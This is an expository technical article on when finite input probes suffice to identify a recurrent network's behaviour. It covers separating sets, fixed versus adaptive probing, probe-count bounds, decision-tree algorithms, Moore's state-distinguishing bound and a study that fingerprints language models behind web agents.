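# When probing a recurrent network with inputs is enough to identify its behaviour

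## What probing a recurrent network means and what it should recover

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a memory, a vector of numbers called the hidden state, from each step to the next. At step t, the network computes an output y_t and a new hidden state h_t from the current input x_t and the previous hidden state h_{t-1}. It applies this same rule, (x_t, h_{t-1}) → (y_t, h_t), at every step, starting from a fixed initial state h_0. The weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine the rule. Engineers have used recurrent networks to build speech recognisers, handwriting readers and language models.

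Probing a recurrent network means feeding it chosen input sequences and recording its outputs, without reading its weights. The record is always finite, but the network has a response to every possible input sequence, so the question is when a finite record determines the network's responses to all other sequences.

### A network small enough to run by hand

Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, works with one of the simplest recurrent designs:

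h_t = tanh(W_xh x_t + W_hh h_{t-1}), with h_0 = 0, and y_t = W_hy h_t.

The three W's are weight matrices, and tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. For a toy case, take two hidden neurons, a and b. Neuron a receives the input with weight 1, neuron b receives the previous value of a with weight 1, and the output is the difference between them:

a_t = tanh(x_t), b_t = tanh(a_{t-1}), y_t = a_t − b_t.

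Starting from zero, the inputs 1, 1, 0 give this run:

| Step | Input | a | b | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.762 | 0 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.762 | 0.642 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.642 | −0.642 |

The network computes roughly how much the input has changed. The input 1 produces 0.762 at the first step and 0.120 at the second, because b then depends on the earlier input. A feedforward network has no hidden state and would return the same number both times, so it can be probed with one input at a time. Probing a recurrent network requires whole input histories, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With four input symbols, there are 4^42, or about 2 × 10^25, sequences of length 42.

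Short probes can also miss part of the network. Every one-step probe of the toy returns tanh(x), as it would if neuron b were deleted. If b feeds a third neuron, the third feeds a fourth, and so on up to n neurons, the last one stays at zero for the first n − 1 steps, and the outputs from those steps contain no evidence that it exists.

### Reading the weights or recording the answers

To compare thousands of networks, or to predict something about one of them, people usually start by turning each network into a vector. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber, 2024) distinguishes two ways of doing this. A *mechanistic* method builds the vector from the weights, while a *functionalist* method runs the network on probe inputs and builds the vector from the outputs. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues,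 2026) makes the same distinction but calls the methods model-based and model-free.

The weights determine everything a network does, but reading them is not clearly safer than probing, because many different weight settings produce the same behaviour. Swapping the names of a and b in the toy network changes the input weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1), moves the single recurrent connection to the opposite corner of its matrix, and changes the output weights from (1, −1) to (−1, 1). The weights are now different, but every output on every sequence is the same as before. A layer of n neurons can be ordered in n! ways without changing what the network does, though in a recurrent layer the renaming has to be consistent across time as well as across layers. For an LSTM (long short-term memory network, a widely used design in which four gates control what the memory keeps), Herrmann and colleagues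 list what must be reordered together: the rows of all eight weight matrices in the layer, the eight bias vectors, the columns of the four hidden-to-hidden matrices, and the columns of the next layer's input matrices. The LSTMs they studied have two layers of 32 neurons, so reordering alone gives each network about 7 × 10^70 equivalent weight settings.

Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), changing the weight into b to −1 and its output weight to +1 also leaves the output unchanged. With two orderings of the units and four choices of sign, the toy network has eight weight settings that produce the same output.

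*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) calls a transformation a *universal symmetry* if it preserves the function at every setting of the weights, as renaming does, and calls an equivalence *accidental* if it holds only at particular settings. For example, if the output weight of b is zero, the weight into b can be 1 or 50 without changing any output. A weight-reading method can have the universal symmetries built into it, but this leaves the accidental equivalences unaddressed.

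Two weight settings that compute the same function give the same outputs, so recording outputs avoids the problem of recognising that the settings are equivalent. For the simplest networks, the outputs can also preserve all the information in the weights. *Policy Evaluation Networks* (Harb, Schaul and colleagues, 2020) considers a linear network with weight vector θ, whose output on input s is θ·s. Feeding it n inputs gives n such products, which is what the first layer of a weight-reading network with n units would compute from θ. With as many linearly independent inputs as there are weights, one can solve for θ.

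With hidden neurons, the two methods differ. Herrmann and colleagues point out that no probing method can distinguish two recurrent networks that compute the same function by different algorithms. Whether that matters depends on what one wants to know. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) separates properties that depend only on the function, such as a model's accuracy, from properties that survive renaming but still depend on the particular weights, such as the norm of the weight vector or the curvature of the training loss. In the toy example with a disconnected b, the settings 1 and 50 have very different norms, but no probe can reveal which setting the network has. An interpretability researcher who wants to know *how* a network counts, rather than whether it counts correctly, faces the same limitation.

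The idea of one network querying another goes back at least to Schmidhuber (2015), in *On Learning to Think*. There a large recurrent network M first learns to predict an environment, and its weights are then frozen. A smaller network C learns a separate task, with extra connections through which it can send queries into M and read activations out. The purpose was to solve C's task faster by reusing what M had stored, not to identify M, and in one variant C could also read M's weights. Harb and colleagues used queries to describe the network itself. They wanted to predict how much reward a policy (a network that maps situations to actions) would earn, so they fed each policy a small set of artificial situations, joined the resulting actions into a "fingerprint" and trained a predictor on it, tuning the situations and the predictor together by gradient descent. Faccio, Herrmann and colleagues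 (2022), in *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies*, used the same method and gave the symmetries of the weights as a reason to prefer it. The policies in both studies were feedforward. Herrmann and colleagues applied fingerprinting to recurrent weights in 2024. They replaced single probing inputs with sequences, added a version in which each input depends on the outputs so far, and gave a theory of identifying a function from a known list, along with experiments on trained encoders.

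### Behaviour, equivalence and separating sets

The *behaviour* of a network is the map from each input sequence to the outputs the network gives when started from its fixed initial state. Two networks are *functionally equivalent* if they have the same behaviour, even if their weights or internal steps differ. Probing can recover at most a network's behaviour, and a guarantee gives conditions under which it recovers all of it.

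No guarantee is possible without some prior assumption about the unknown network. The *network class* is the set of networks it is assumed to belong to. A *separating set* for a class is a set of probes such that any two members with different behaviour respond differently to at least one probe. For example, if neuron b has an adjustable gain g, so that y_t = a_t − g·b_t, the class might contain just two networks, with g = 0 and g = 1. One-step probes do not separate them, but the sequence (1, 0) does, because its second output is −0.642·g. The same sequence separates the infinite class in which g can be any real number, provided the output can be read exactly, so having infinitely many candidates is not in itself an obstacle.

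A *reset* returns a recurrent network to its initial state before a new probe. This is trivial on one's own computer, but a system that somebody else runs may not allow it. Without a reset, one probe can affect the output of the next. In the toy network, if the last input was 1, a new probe that begins with 1 returns 0.762 − 0.642·g instead of 0.762. An input of 0 between the two probes removes this effect, because the network's memory goes back only one step. A network that stores a symbol indefinitely may have no input that clears it.

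The *horizon* is the length of the longest input sequence on which a guarantee about behaviour holds. A guarantee with horizon 42 does not cover step 43, when the last neuron in a long chain might first become active. For some purposes, a limited horizon is enough. Herrmann and colleagues trained their language-modelling LSTMs on sequences of length 42, and someone who never runs those networks for longer doesn't need a longer horizon in practice.

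*Fixed probing* means choosing all the probes before seeing any answers. In *adaptive probing*, each probe may depend on earlier answers. Herrmann and colleagues call these non-interactive and interactive probing. In the older literature on testing finite-state machines, where Yannakakis and others compare the resources each kind requires, a fixed test is called a preset test.

Adaptive probing can take far fewer probes than a fixed set, even in the toy class. Suppose g is one of 1,024 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and the experimenter sees only whether an output is positive. The probe (1, x) has second output tanh(x) − 0.642·g, so its sign shows whether g is below a threshold set by x. An adaptive experimenter can halve the range with each probe and find g in ten. A fixed set needs a threshold between every two neighbouring values, so it takes 1,023 probes. If the experimenter can read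 the exact output, one probe is enough either way.

### What it takes for the answers to be rich

Herrmann and colleagues discuss conditions under which probing can generate "rich representations" of a network. "Rich" can be defined precisely to mean that the network's responses to the probes distinguish all behaviours in the class, and that the properties of interest can be computed from those responses.

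*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) represents a network f with weights θ by the list of its outputs (f_θ(p_1), …, f_θ(p_N)) on probes p_1, …, p_N. It writes a property of the network's function, such as test accuracy, as a map Λ(f_θ). For a recurrent network, each probe p_j is a sequence, and each entry in the list is the resulting sequence of outputs. If the probes form a separating set, two networks with the same list have the same behaviour and so the same value of Λ. Every property of behaviour is therefore a function of the list, with no further assumption needed.

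The function from answers to properties may still be useless in practice. In the toy class, the probe (1, 0) determines whether g is exactly zero, but even a tiny measurement error makes the result unreliable, because a gain of 0.000001 gives almost the same answer as a gain of zero. The answers may also determine other properties that take too long to compute to be practical. Sarangi and colleagues therefore treat the step from answers to properties as a separate theorem. Under their assumptions, a model that takes enough answers as input can approximate the properties of the function they consider.

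Predicting a single property often requires much less than full separation, because the probes only have to distinguish networks that differ in that property. *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) used probing states to evaluate and improve policies for two simulated robots. It reports that a randomly initialised policy could learn optimal behaviour from how it should act in three learned states for the Swimmer robot and five for the Hopper. Actions in five states cannot determine a policy over a continuous state space, but the task didn't require that. This is useful for applications, but it also means that success in predicting one property is weak evidence that a network's answers to the probes determine its behaviour.

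### The class, the inputs and the access

Every guarantee about probing depends on three things, and a change in any of them can turn a true statement into a false one.

The network class comes before the others. If the toy chain has a third neuron with its own output gain, the sequence (1, 0) no longer separates the class, because the new neuron first affects the output at step three. If chains can have any length, no finite set of probes separates the class, because some chain is always longer than the longest probe. The activation function matters as well as the size. Sarangi and colleagues prove that finitely many probes suffice for feedforward networks built from smooth functions of the tanh kind, but that no finite set suffices with ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, even with three hidden neurons.

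The choice of inputs matters because two networks can agree on every input tested and still differ on others. Dräger trained tanh networks on a copy task, in which the network receives eight vectors of +1s and −1s, then only zeros, and has to keep reproducing what it received. In one trained network of 72 neurons, deleting a chosen block of the recurrent matrix left replay accuracy at 1.00 over 128 further steps, while deleting another block cut it to about 0.64. Dräger calls the match between the original and the first altered network an approximate equivalence restricted to the task. The restriction matters because the accuracy score counts only the signs of the outputs, and the test sequences all have the same form. An experimenter who used only those sequences and that score could not tell the two networks apart, and would have no grounds for saying what either does on other inputs.

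Access covers resets, noise and how much of each output the experimenter sees. In the toy class, an exact reading of the probe (1, 0) gives g exactly. Rounding the output to one decimal place leaves g uncertain by about 0.08 either way, and a bare label gives one comparison per probe. Theorems tend to assume exact readings. Sontag's *For differential equations with r parameters, 2r+1 experiments are enough for identification* attaches the condition "assuming exact measurements" to the result in its title. Sarangi and colleagues consider going beyond outputs by recording the activations of every hidden layer on each probe, which lowers the number of probes they need, but an experimenter who can do that can already see inside the network. With outputs only, the easiest case to analyse is a class that consists of a finite list the experimenter has in advance.

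## Identifying a network from a known finite list

Herrmann and colleagues give a theory for the case where the list of candidates is finite. Their model has n functions, f_1 to f_n, from natural numbers to natural numbers. The interrogator, itself a computer program, is given the programs of all n functions. It is also given one of the functions, f_C, as a black box, so it can only input a number x and read f_C(x). It has to find the i for which f_C = f_i, using as few probes as possible.

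Although this model does not include recurrent networks explicitly, it can represent one with a finite input alphabet and finite precision, provided every probe starts from the same initial state. One number encodes the whole input sequence and another encodes the output. Herrmann and colleagues admit only functions that halt on every input, which they call a minor limitation because people almost always run recurrent networks for a finite time. They also point out that recurrent networks of finite size and precision are weaker than general computers, but they expect the theory to carry over because it depends mainly on how much the interrogator can compute compared with the functions on the list. Their expectation seems right for the number of probes, because the proofs use little more than the fact that any two functions differ on some input. But the effort of finding the probes depends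 heavily on the kind of function.

### What the model assumes

Herrmann and colleagues state some of the assumptions, and others come with the set-up.

- The list is finite. Take the infinite list of functions that return 0 on one secret input and return x on every other input x. After any finite number of probes, infinitely many candidates may remain.
- The true function is on the list. If it isn't, the interrogator may still name a candidate, whichever one happens to fit the replies.
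- No two functions on the list are the same. Given two programs for the same function, an interrogator that searches for an input to separate them never stops searching. It cannot weed out such pairs beforehand, because no program can decide in general whether two programs compute the same function.
- Every function halts on every input. Suppose two functions agree everywhere except on input 5, where one returns 0 and the other runs forever. If the second is in the black box, the interrogator waits for a reply and never has grounds to stop waiting.
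- The interrogator has the programs. Without them it could record replies, but it could not work out which candidate they came from or which inputs to try.
- Replies are exact and repeatable. If a network answers at random, one reply makes a candidate less likely without ruling it out, and the best possible guarantee is a small probability of error.
- Each probe starts afresh. For a recurrent network this means a reset. Imagine two networks that differ only in their response to the symbol a at the very first step. An experimenter who has no reset and begins with b can never tell them apart. (Automata theory has a name, distinguishing sequences, for single runs that reveal which state a known machine started in.)

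### Why n − 1 fixed probes are enough

The first proposition is that n − 1 fixed probes always identify the function. The proof sorts the candidates with a tree of splits.

From any group of two or more candidates, the interrogator can pick two members, f_a and f_b. Both halt on every input and they differ on at least one, so the interrogator can compute f_a(0) and f_b(0), then f_a(1) and f_b(1), and so on until it reaches an x on which they disagree. That x splits the group into the functions that return f_a(x) on input x and those that don't. Neither part is empty, because f_a is in the first and f_b is in the second.

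The interrogator splits the full list this way, then keeps splitting any part with more than one function until each part has exactly one. Each split adds one part, so going from one part to n takes exactly n − 1 splits. The interrogator then feeds the black box the inputs used in all the splits. Exactly one split separates any two candidates, and their replies to the input used there differ. The inputs are therefore a separating set, and only one candidate matches all the replies. The construction doesn't use the black box, so the probing is fixed.

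For functions that return only 0 or 1, John Adrian Bondy published the result in 1972 as a theorem about telling sets apart, long before the theory of probing networks was developed.

Many lists need far fewer probes. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of constant functions, where f_i returns i whatever the input. The tree still has n − 1 splits, but all of them can use the same input, so one probe identifies the function. The proof is wasteful here because it uses only whether a reply equals f_a(x), not the value of a reply that differs.

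### A list on which adaptive probing does not help

The second proposition is that for some lists nothing below n − 1 will do, even with adaptive probing. The list that proves it consists of the functions ξ_1, …, ξ_n, where ξ_i(x) = 0 if x = i, and ξ_i(x) = x otherwise. With four candidates, the replies are:

| Function | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ξ_1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
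| ξ_2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| ξ_3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| ξ_4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Probing with x tests only the candidate ξ_x, so a miss rules out only that candidate. In the worst case every probe misses. After n − 2 misses, two candidates remain, and the interrogator needs one more probe. Adapting does not help in this case, because the interrogator knew in advance what a miss would look like and could have chosen each probe before starting.

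Adaptive probing takes fewer probes on average because the interrogator can stop at the first hit. If all n candidates are equally likely, the average is (n − 1)(n + 2)/(2n). For 216 candidates that is about 108.5 probes, while a fixed set always takes 215.

The recurrent counterpart of this list is a set of networks that behave identically, except that each responds differently to its own secret input sequence. If the secret can be any sequence of length 42 over a four-symbol alphabet, there are roughly 10²⁵ possibilities, and no way of choosing probes does better than trying them one at a time.

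### A list on which it saves exponentially many probes

The third proposition is that on some lists adaptive probing needs exponentially fewer probes than fixed probing. Herrmann and colleagues prove it with a family of artificial languages. Each language has k symbols, a₁ to a_k, and its strings have the form

a₁ⁿ a₂^(n+m₂) a₃^(n+m₃) … a_k^(n+m_k).

The number n varies from string to string. The offsets m₂, …, m_k are fixed for each language. Each offset is a whole number from 1 to M, so there are M^(k−1) languages. The list contains one function for each language. Given a string, the function returns the symbols that may come next, or no symbols if the string is already complete or is not the beginning of any string in the language.

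With M = 6, k = 4 and the symbols a, b, c and d, there are 6³ = 216 languages. In the language with offsets 2, 1 and 3, the string for n = 1 is a bbb cc dddd. The function for this language returns b for ab, c for abbb, d for abbbcc, and an empty output for abbbb.

An adaptive interrogator can use the black box to generate a whole string. It first feeds in ab. A single a followed by b means that n = 1, and from there on each partial string allows only one next symbol. The interrogator appends that symbol, feeds in the longer string, and repeats until the reply is empty. It then counts the b's, c's and d's and subtracts 1 from each count to get the offsets.

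A fixed interrogator cannot follow the string because it has to choose its probes before it knows any of the offsets. A probe can help identify the last offset only if it reaches the d's with the right numbers of b's and c's. There are 36 combinations of these numbers, and a probe that uses any of the 35 wrong ones gets an empty reply whatever the last offset is. With the right combination, telling the six possible last offsets apart takes five probes with different numbers of d's, since each probe reveals only whether more d's may follow. The interrogator doesn't know which combination is right, so it has to prepare five probes for each, or 180 in total.

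The proof gives M^(k−1) − M² = 180 probes for fixed probing and M(k − 1) = 18 for adaptive probing, but neither count is exact. With n = 1, each block after the first can have up to M + 1 = 7 symbols, so the adaptive run as described takes up to 21 probes. The figure of 18 would be right for n = 0, where the run starts with b. The formula for fixed probing is a sum of terms M^j(M − 1), starting at j = 2. For k = 4 the sum has only one term, the 180 probes for the last block, and for k = 3 it has none, which would mean that 36 languages need no probes. Starting the sum at j = 0 gives 5 + 30 + 180 = 215, which is again one less than the number of languages.

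The exact minimum for 216 languages lies in between, at 198. The 180 probes are unavoidable, but the 36 languages whose last offset is 1 give an empty reply to all of them, so separating these languages takes 18 more. For each of the six possible numbers of b's, the interrogator adds three probes, with two, four and six c's. Only the group with the right number of b's gives a non-empty reply. Each probe has three possible replies (c, d or empty), which is enough to determine the number of c's. Fewer than three probes per group cannot distinguish six possibilities.

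These corrections do not affect the proposition, which is about how the number of probes grows. Each additional block multiplies the number of languages by M and the number of fixed probes by roughly M, but adds only M + 1 probes to the adaptive run.

The interrogator can also improve on the adaptive run by testing the middle of the range first when it looks for the number of b's. If it feeds in abbbb, the reply b means more than four, c means exactly four, and an empty reply means fewer. Halving the range takes at most three probes for six possibilities, so three blocks take at most nine. If the interrogator uses all three replies, two probes are enough for the b's and two for the c's, and the total falls to at most seven.

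The comparison between methods also depends on what counts as one probe. The functions in the proof return one reply per string, but a recurrent network gives an output after every symbol. On a network, the whole adaptive run is therefore one sequence of at most 22 symbols, with no reset. The halving method needs a reset before every new string, and its seven strings can contain 98 symbols in total. It uses fewer probes if each string counts as one, as in the proof, but it can need more than four times as much input. Fixed probing takes 36 sequences, one for each combination of b's and c's. The gap between fixed and adaptive probing is still exponential when counted in sequences, because fixed probing needs M^(k−2) and adaptive probing needs one. Herrmann and colleagues later trained LSTMs on 216 languages of almost the same form.

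### How large the advantage can be

These examples don't rule out a larger gap for some other list. Counting gives two limits that hold for every list. They are not among the three propositions, but they can be derived from the shape of a decision tree alone.

Suppose each probe has at most b possible replies. After d probes there are at most b^d different records of replies, whether or not the interrogator chooses probes based on earlier replies. If there are more candidates than records, at least two candidates share a record and the interrogator cannot tell them apart. Identifying one of n candidates therefore takes at least log_b n probes in the worst case. For the 216 languages, no probe has more than three possible replies, so four probes give at most 3⁴ = 81 records and at least five probes are necessary. The method above takes seven, which is at most two more than the minimum.

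If a network's output can be any real number, b is infinite and this limit rules nothing out. In the toy class of two-neuron networks, one exact reading identified the gain. Even coarse outputs can carry a lot of information if the sequence is long. A network that gives one of two labels after each of 42 symbols has about 4.4 × 10¹² possible replies to one sequence. The limit would then allow a single probe to identify one network among trillions of candidates, though such a probe may not exist.

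The second limit runs in the other direction. Suppose an adaptive interrogator never needs more than d probes. It has one first probe, at most b different second probes depending on the first reply, at most b² third probes, and so on. Altogether, the plan contains at most

1 + b + b² + … + b^(d−1) = (b^d − 1)/(b − 1)

probes. A fixed interrogator can feed in all of them and record the replies. It then starts at the beginning of the plan and follows the branches that the recorded replies select, just as the adaptive interrogator would have done. So fixed probing never needs more than (b^d − 1)/(b − 1) probes, and its disadvantage is never worse than exponential.

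The toy class with 1,024 possible gains reaches this limit exactly, since b = 2 and d = 10 give 1,023, the number of fixed probes the class requires. The constant functions and the ξ functions, by contrast, have no gap in the worst case. The length of the list, n, is therefore a poor guide to whether adaptive probing is worthwhile. That depends on how the candidates differ, and in particular on whether an early reply reveals which later probes will be informative.

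### The cost of finding the probes

All these counts leave out the interrogator's own computation, which can be enormous in the general model. Let f_a always return 0, and let f_b(x) return 1 if some program P halts within x steps, and 0 otherwise. If P halts, the two functions first differ when x equals the number of steps P takes to halt. A general formula for how far to search before giving up would solve the halting problem, so no such formula exists. The interrogator knows that its search will end, because the functions are assumed to differ, but it cannot predict when.

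For networks with a finite alphabet and a fixed horizon, the search is bounded, but it may have to try exponentially many sequences. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a hardness result for causal models, a related kind of system in which each variable is computed from some of the others by a fixed rule. A probe sets some variables to chosen values and then reads others. Deciding whether any probe below a given cost can tell two models apart is NP-complete, even if every variable is true or false and depends on at most two others. No fast method can therefore solve every case unless P = NP.

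Once the search is over and the interrogator has a complete table, with a row for each candidate and a column for each probe, it still has to decide which probes to use and in what order. Computer scientists call this the optimal decision tree problem. *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree* (Zhuo and Nagarajan, 2025) lists applications including medical diagnosis, where the candidates are diseases and the probes are tests, and identifying species from a few characteristics. Finding the best tree is NP-hard, and so is getting the average cost within a factor of ln n of the best when some candidates are more likely than others.

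Simple rules still do fairly well. Zhuo and Nagarajan analyse a rule that always picks the probe expected to eliminate the most candidates per unit of cost, and prove that its average cost is at most 8(1 + ln n) times the best possible. Szyfelbein (2026), in *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree*, chooses probes in batches. Each batch is a low-cost set of probes that together split the remaining candidates into groups, each no larger than a fixed fraction of the total. A batch costs at most a constant times as much as the best tree, because the best tree contains such a set. The set consists of the probes encountered by following the tree's largest branch until at most half the candidates remain. Each batch reduces the number of candidates by a constant factor, so the number of batches is logarithmic and the worst-case cost is below 3.65 log₂ n times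 the best possible.

For 216 candidates that factor is about 28. If the best tree has depth seven, the guarantee is 198 probes, hardly better than the 215 that the splitting tree gives without optimisation. Such guarantees are informative for very long lists, but for a short list it makes more sense to run the rule and count the probes.

Choosing a small fixed set of probes is a covering problem. Each probe covers the pairs of candidates it separates, and the set must cover every pair. The interrogator can build the set by repeatedly adding the probe that covers the most new pairs per unit of cost. Khanzadeh and colleagues show that, for n candidates, the total cost of this set is at most 1 + ln(n(n − 1)/2) times the minimum. With 216 candidates, the factor is about 11.

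### How many probes real lists take

Khanzadeh and colleagues also measured how much adaptive probing saves on trained networks. They audited 50 small image classifiers that each received three handwritten digits in red or green ink. In the images available for observation, large digits were always red and small ones always green, so nobody could tell from the outputs whether a network responded to shape or colour. The network could follow one of four rules for each digit: respond to shape, to colour, only to both together, or to either. This gave a list of 4³ = 64 candidates. A probe changed the image by recolouring digits or swapping them for digits of the other size, and each change counted as one unit.

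Their adaptive procedure picks the lowest-cost probe for which the remaining candidates predict different outputs, removes those whose predictions were wrong, and repeats. It stops when no probe within a cost limit separates the remaining candidates. The candidates therefore don't all have to be different. If two of them give the same output on every probe within the limit, the procedure can't separate them, and if both remain at the end, it shows only that the network behaves as they do up to that limit. For n candidates, the procedure needs at most n − 1 probes, which is the familiar upper bound.

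With up to two changes per probe, the procedure never needed more than six probes, which is log₂ 64 and so the fewest that any method with yes-or-no replies can guarantee. It made 8.6 changes on average, compared with 15.1 for the greedy fixed set and 25.9 for random probing with the same stopping rule. Someone who already knew the answer and only had to rule out the alternatives would have needed 7.0. In 15,000 comparisons, which covered different limits on changes and also probes that overwrote units inside the network, the fixed set needed more changes than the procedure in 4,887 and fewer in 15. The fixed set can sometimes need fewer because both methods choose step by step and neither is optimal.

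Adaptive probing reduced the amount of probing by a bit under half in the two-change setting, and made no difference in about two thirds of all the comparisons. This reduction is useful but far smaller than the exponential gap for the language family. Early replies help somewhat in choosing later probes, because a digit that the network isn't currently using for its output stays hidden until a probe changes which digit it uses. But there are only three digits, so the chain of probes that depend on earlier replies is short.

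Identifying a large language model from a list raises a different difficulty, because its replies vary from one attempt to the next. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) considers a website that wants to know which language model is behind a visiting AI agent but cannot query the model directly. In place of the usual test for human visitors, the site shows the agent multiple-choice questions, most of which have no single correct answer. When asked to pick a colour of the rainbow in 20 trials each, DeepSeek-V4-Flash always chose red and Claude-Sonnet-5 always chose blue. A question's wording can determine whether it distinguishes the models. Four models all named the lion as the most iconic symbol of Africa, but each had a different favourite when asked simply to choose an African animal.

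Yan and colleagues used 30 such questions and 25 models. They first had each model answer every question about 50 times and recorded how often it chose each option. To identify an unknown model, their method calculates how probable its answers would be for each candidate and picks the one with the highest probability. All the questions are fixed in advance. With five questions, mean accuracy was 91.7%, but accuracy for the hardest model was only 64.8%. With ten, the mean was 99%, and with 21, accuracy was at least 99% for every model. Asking the models what they are works much worse. Only 20 of 250 replies gave the exact name, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified itself as gpt-4o-mini in all ten of its replies.

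If the replies were deterministic, 24 fixed questions would always be enough to tell 25 different models apart, and a few well-chosen ones might work. Because the replies are random, some error remains even after 21 questions. Most of the extra questions are needed to separate pairs of closely related models. The method mistook Grok-4.5 for Grok-4.6 in 6.0% of trials after ten questions and in 0.2% after 21.

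The order of the questions matters too. The figures of 10 and 21 come from ranking each question separately by the variety of answer options that different models proposed for it. In a preliminary experiment, Yan and colleagues instead chose questions that complement one another, and the figures fell to 8 and 15. This is again the covering problem, in which a second question adds little if it separates the same pairs of models as the first.

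Preparing the questions and reference answers accounted for almost all of the cost. It took 76 million tokens, at an estimated price of $485. Finding good sets of answer options used about two thirds of those tokens. Asking an unknown model 10 to 30 questions costs between 5 and 14 cents. For a list that will be used many times, a few extra probes per identification add little compared with the work of choosing the probes.

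### When the true network is not on the list

The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the list contains the right answer, and adaptive probing is particularly bad at detecting when it doesn't. To show this, Khanzadeh and colleagues built ten networks in which an internal unit appeared to represent the first digit, but the output ignored that unit and used a separate pathway. In every candidate on the list, the output depended on the unit. When they allowed probes that overwrote internal units as well as probes that changed the image, no candidate matched any of the networks.

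The adaptive procedure still finished normally. With up to two changes per probe, every run ended with the surviving candidates in agreement, but every conclusion was wrong. The procedure uses only probes on which the candidates' predictions differ. All the candidates made the same false prediction about the ignored unit, so the procedure never tested it.

Using some probes on inputs where the remaining candidates agree can expose a wrong conclusion. Twenty random probes exposed 93% of the wrong conclusions. In general, if the network differs from the remaining candidates' shared prediction on a fraction ρ of the possible probes, it takes about ln(1/β)/ρ random probes to catch the error with probability 1 − β. If it differs on 5% of probes, catching the error with 95% probability takes about 60. If it differs on only one unknown sequence out of 10²⁵, any practical number of random probes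 will almost certainly miss it.

When replies are random, answers that differ from every candidate's usual ones don't prove that a network is missing from the list, so the experimenter has to set a threshold for rejecting it. Yan and colleagues removed 5 of their 25 models from the reference table and rejected any model whose answers didn't fit any of the remaining 20 well enough. When they set the threshold to wrongly reject about 5% of known models, the method correctly rejected 89.9% of unknown ones. A stricter threshold, which wrongly rejected about 10% of known models, raised this to 94.5%.

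A model on the list may not match the behaviour recorded in its entry. One of the agents in the study, OpenClaw, adds a notice that external content is untrusted, which changed some models' choices. Ten answers identified Claude-Sonnet-5 only 67.1% of the time inside OpenClaw, compared with 100% inside another agent, Hermes. Collecting three answers to each question instead of one raised the OpenClaw rate to 96.5%.

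## Networks with finitely many states

A recurrent network that runs on a computer always belongs to a finite class, even if nobody has listed the members of that class. The computer stores the hidden state in a fixed number of bits, so the state can take only finitely many values. If the input alphabet is also finite, the update rule can be written as a finite table, with one entry for each combination of state and input symbol. Such a network is a *finite automaton*, or finite-state machine, provided its arithmetic is repeatable. Computer scientists have studied how to test and identify these machines since the 1950s.

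### Counting the states

Each layer of the two-layer LSTMs that Herrmann and colleagues trained carries an output vector and a vector of memory cells from one step to the next. Each vector has 32 numbers, so the full state has 2 × 2 × 32 = 128 numbers. At 32 bits each, that makes 4,096 bits and up to 2^4096 states, or about 10^1233. Most of these never occur. With four symbols, there are about 2.6 × 10^25 input histories of up to 42 steps, so a network can visit at most that many states in 42 steps.

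The behaviour may need far fewer states. Two states are equivalent if every input sequence produces the same outputs from both, and merging equivalent states gives the *minimal* automaton. For example, if the two-neuron toy network, y_t = a_t − b_t, receives only the inputs 0 and 1, its hidden vector (a, b) takes four values. But b has no effect on later outputs, so the minimal automaton has two states, one for each possible last input.

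The formal languages need more states. For strings with n a's, n b's, n c's and n d's, where n is at most 10, an automaton that gives the legal next symbols, including the end marker, needs 123 states: 11 for the number of a's so far, 55 for positions in the b's, 45 for positions in the c's, 11 for the number of d's still to come, and one for illegal strings. That is a lot for such a simple language, but far fewer than 10^1233.

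### How long a probe has to be

In 1956 Edward Moore proved that for any two inequivalent states of a machine with n states, there is an input sequence of at most n − 1 symbols that tells them apart.

Two states belong to the same group if they give the same outputs on every input sequence of length k. At k = 0, all states form a single group. Raising k by one either splits a group or changes nothing, and if it changes nothing, longer sequences won't split any group either. To prove this, suppose that going from k to k + 1 splits nothing, but two states give different outputs on some sequence of length k + 2. The first symbol either produces different outputs at once or leads to two states that differ on the remaining k + 1 symbols. In the second case, those two states already differ on some sequence of length k, so the original pair differs on one of length k + 1. In both cases, k + 1 symbols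 are enough to distinguish the original pair. Each increase in k therefore adds at least one group until the splitting stops. Since n states can form at most n groups, the splitting stops by k = n − 1.

The same argument bounds the input length needed to compare two networks. Two n-state machines can be treated as one machine with 2n states. If their initial states are inequivalent, a sequence of at most 2n − 1 symbols separates them. So two networks that agree on every sequence of length 2n − 1 agree on all sequences, and the sequences of length 2n − 1 form a separating set for networks with at most n states.

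For a network with three states and two input symbols, the test set contains all 2^5 = 32 sequences of length 5. For ten states and four symbols, it contains all 4^19 sequences of length 19, or about 270 billion. If two networks with up to 21 states each agree on all sequences of length 42, they behave identically, but networks with 123 states require sequences of length 245. If the only known limit on the number of states is the hardware bound of 2^4096, the required length is 2^4097 − 1, which is too long to test in practice.

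Some bound is essential, though, as it was for the chains of neurons. Lee and Yannakakis point out in *Conformance Testing* that, for any given test, one can easily construct a faulty machine that passes it. Such a machine could use a counter to change its output only after the longest probe. The counter requires extra states, so a bound on the number of states n rules it out.

### Learning an automaton step by step

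Trying every sequence up to Moore's length is wasteful if the network is simple. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) gives a much more efficient method, L\*, which uses two kinds of query. In a *membership query*, which is an ordinary probe, the learner asks for the network's output on one sequence. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete automaton and asks whether it behaves the same as the network. If it doesn't, the reply includes a counterexample, a sequence on which the two differ.

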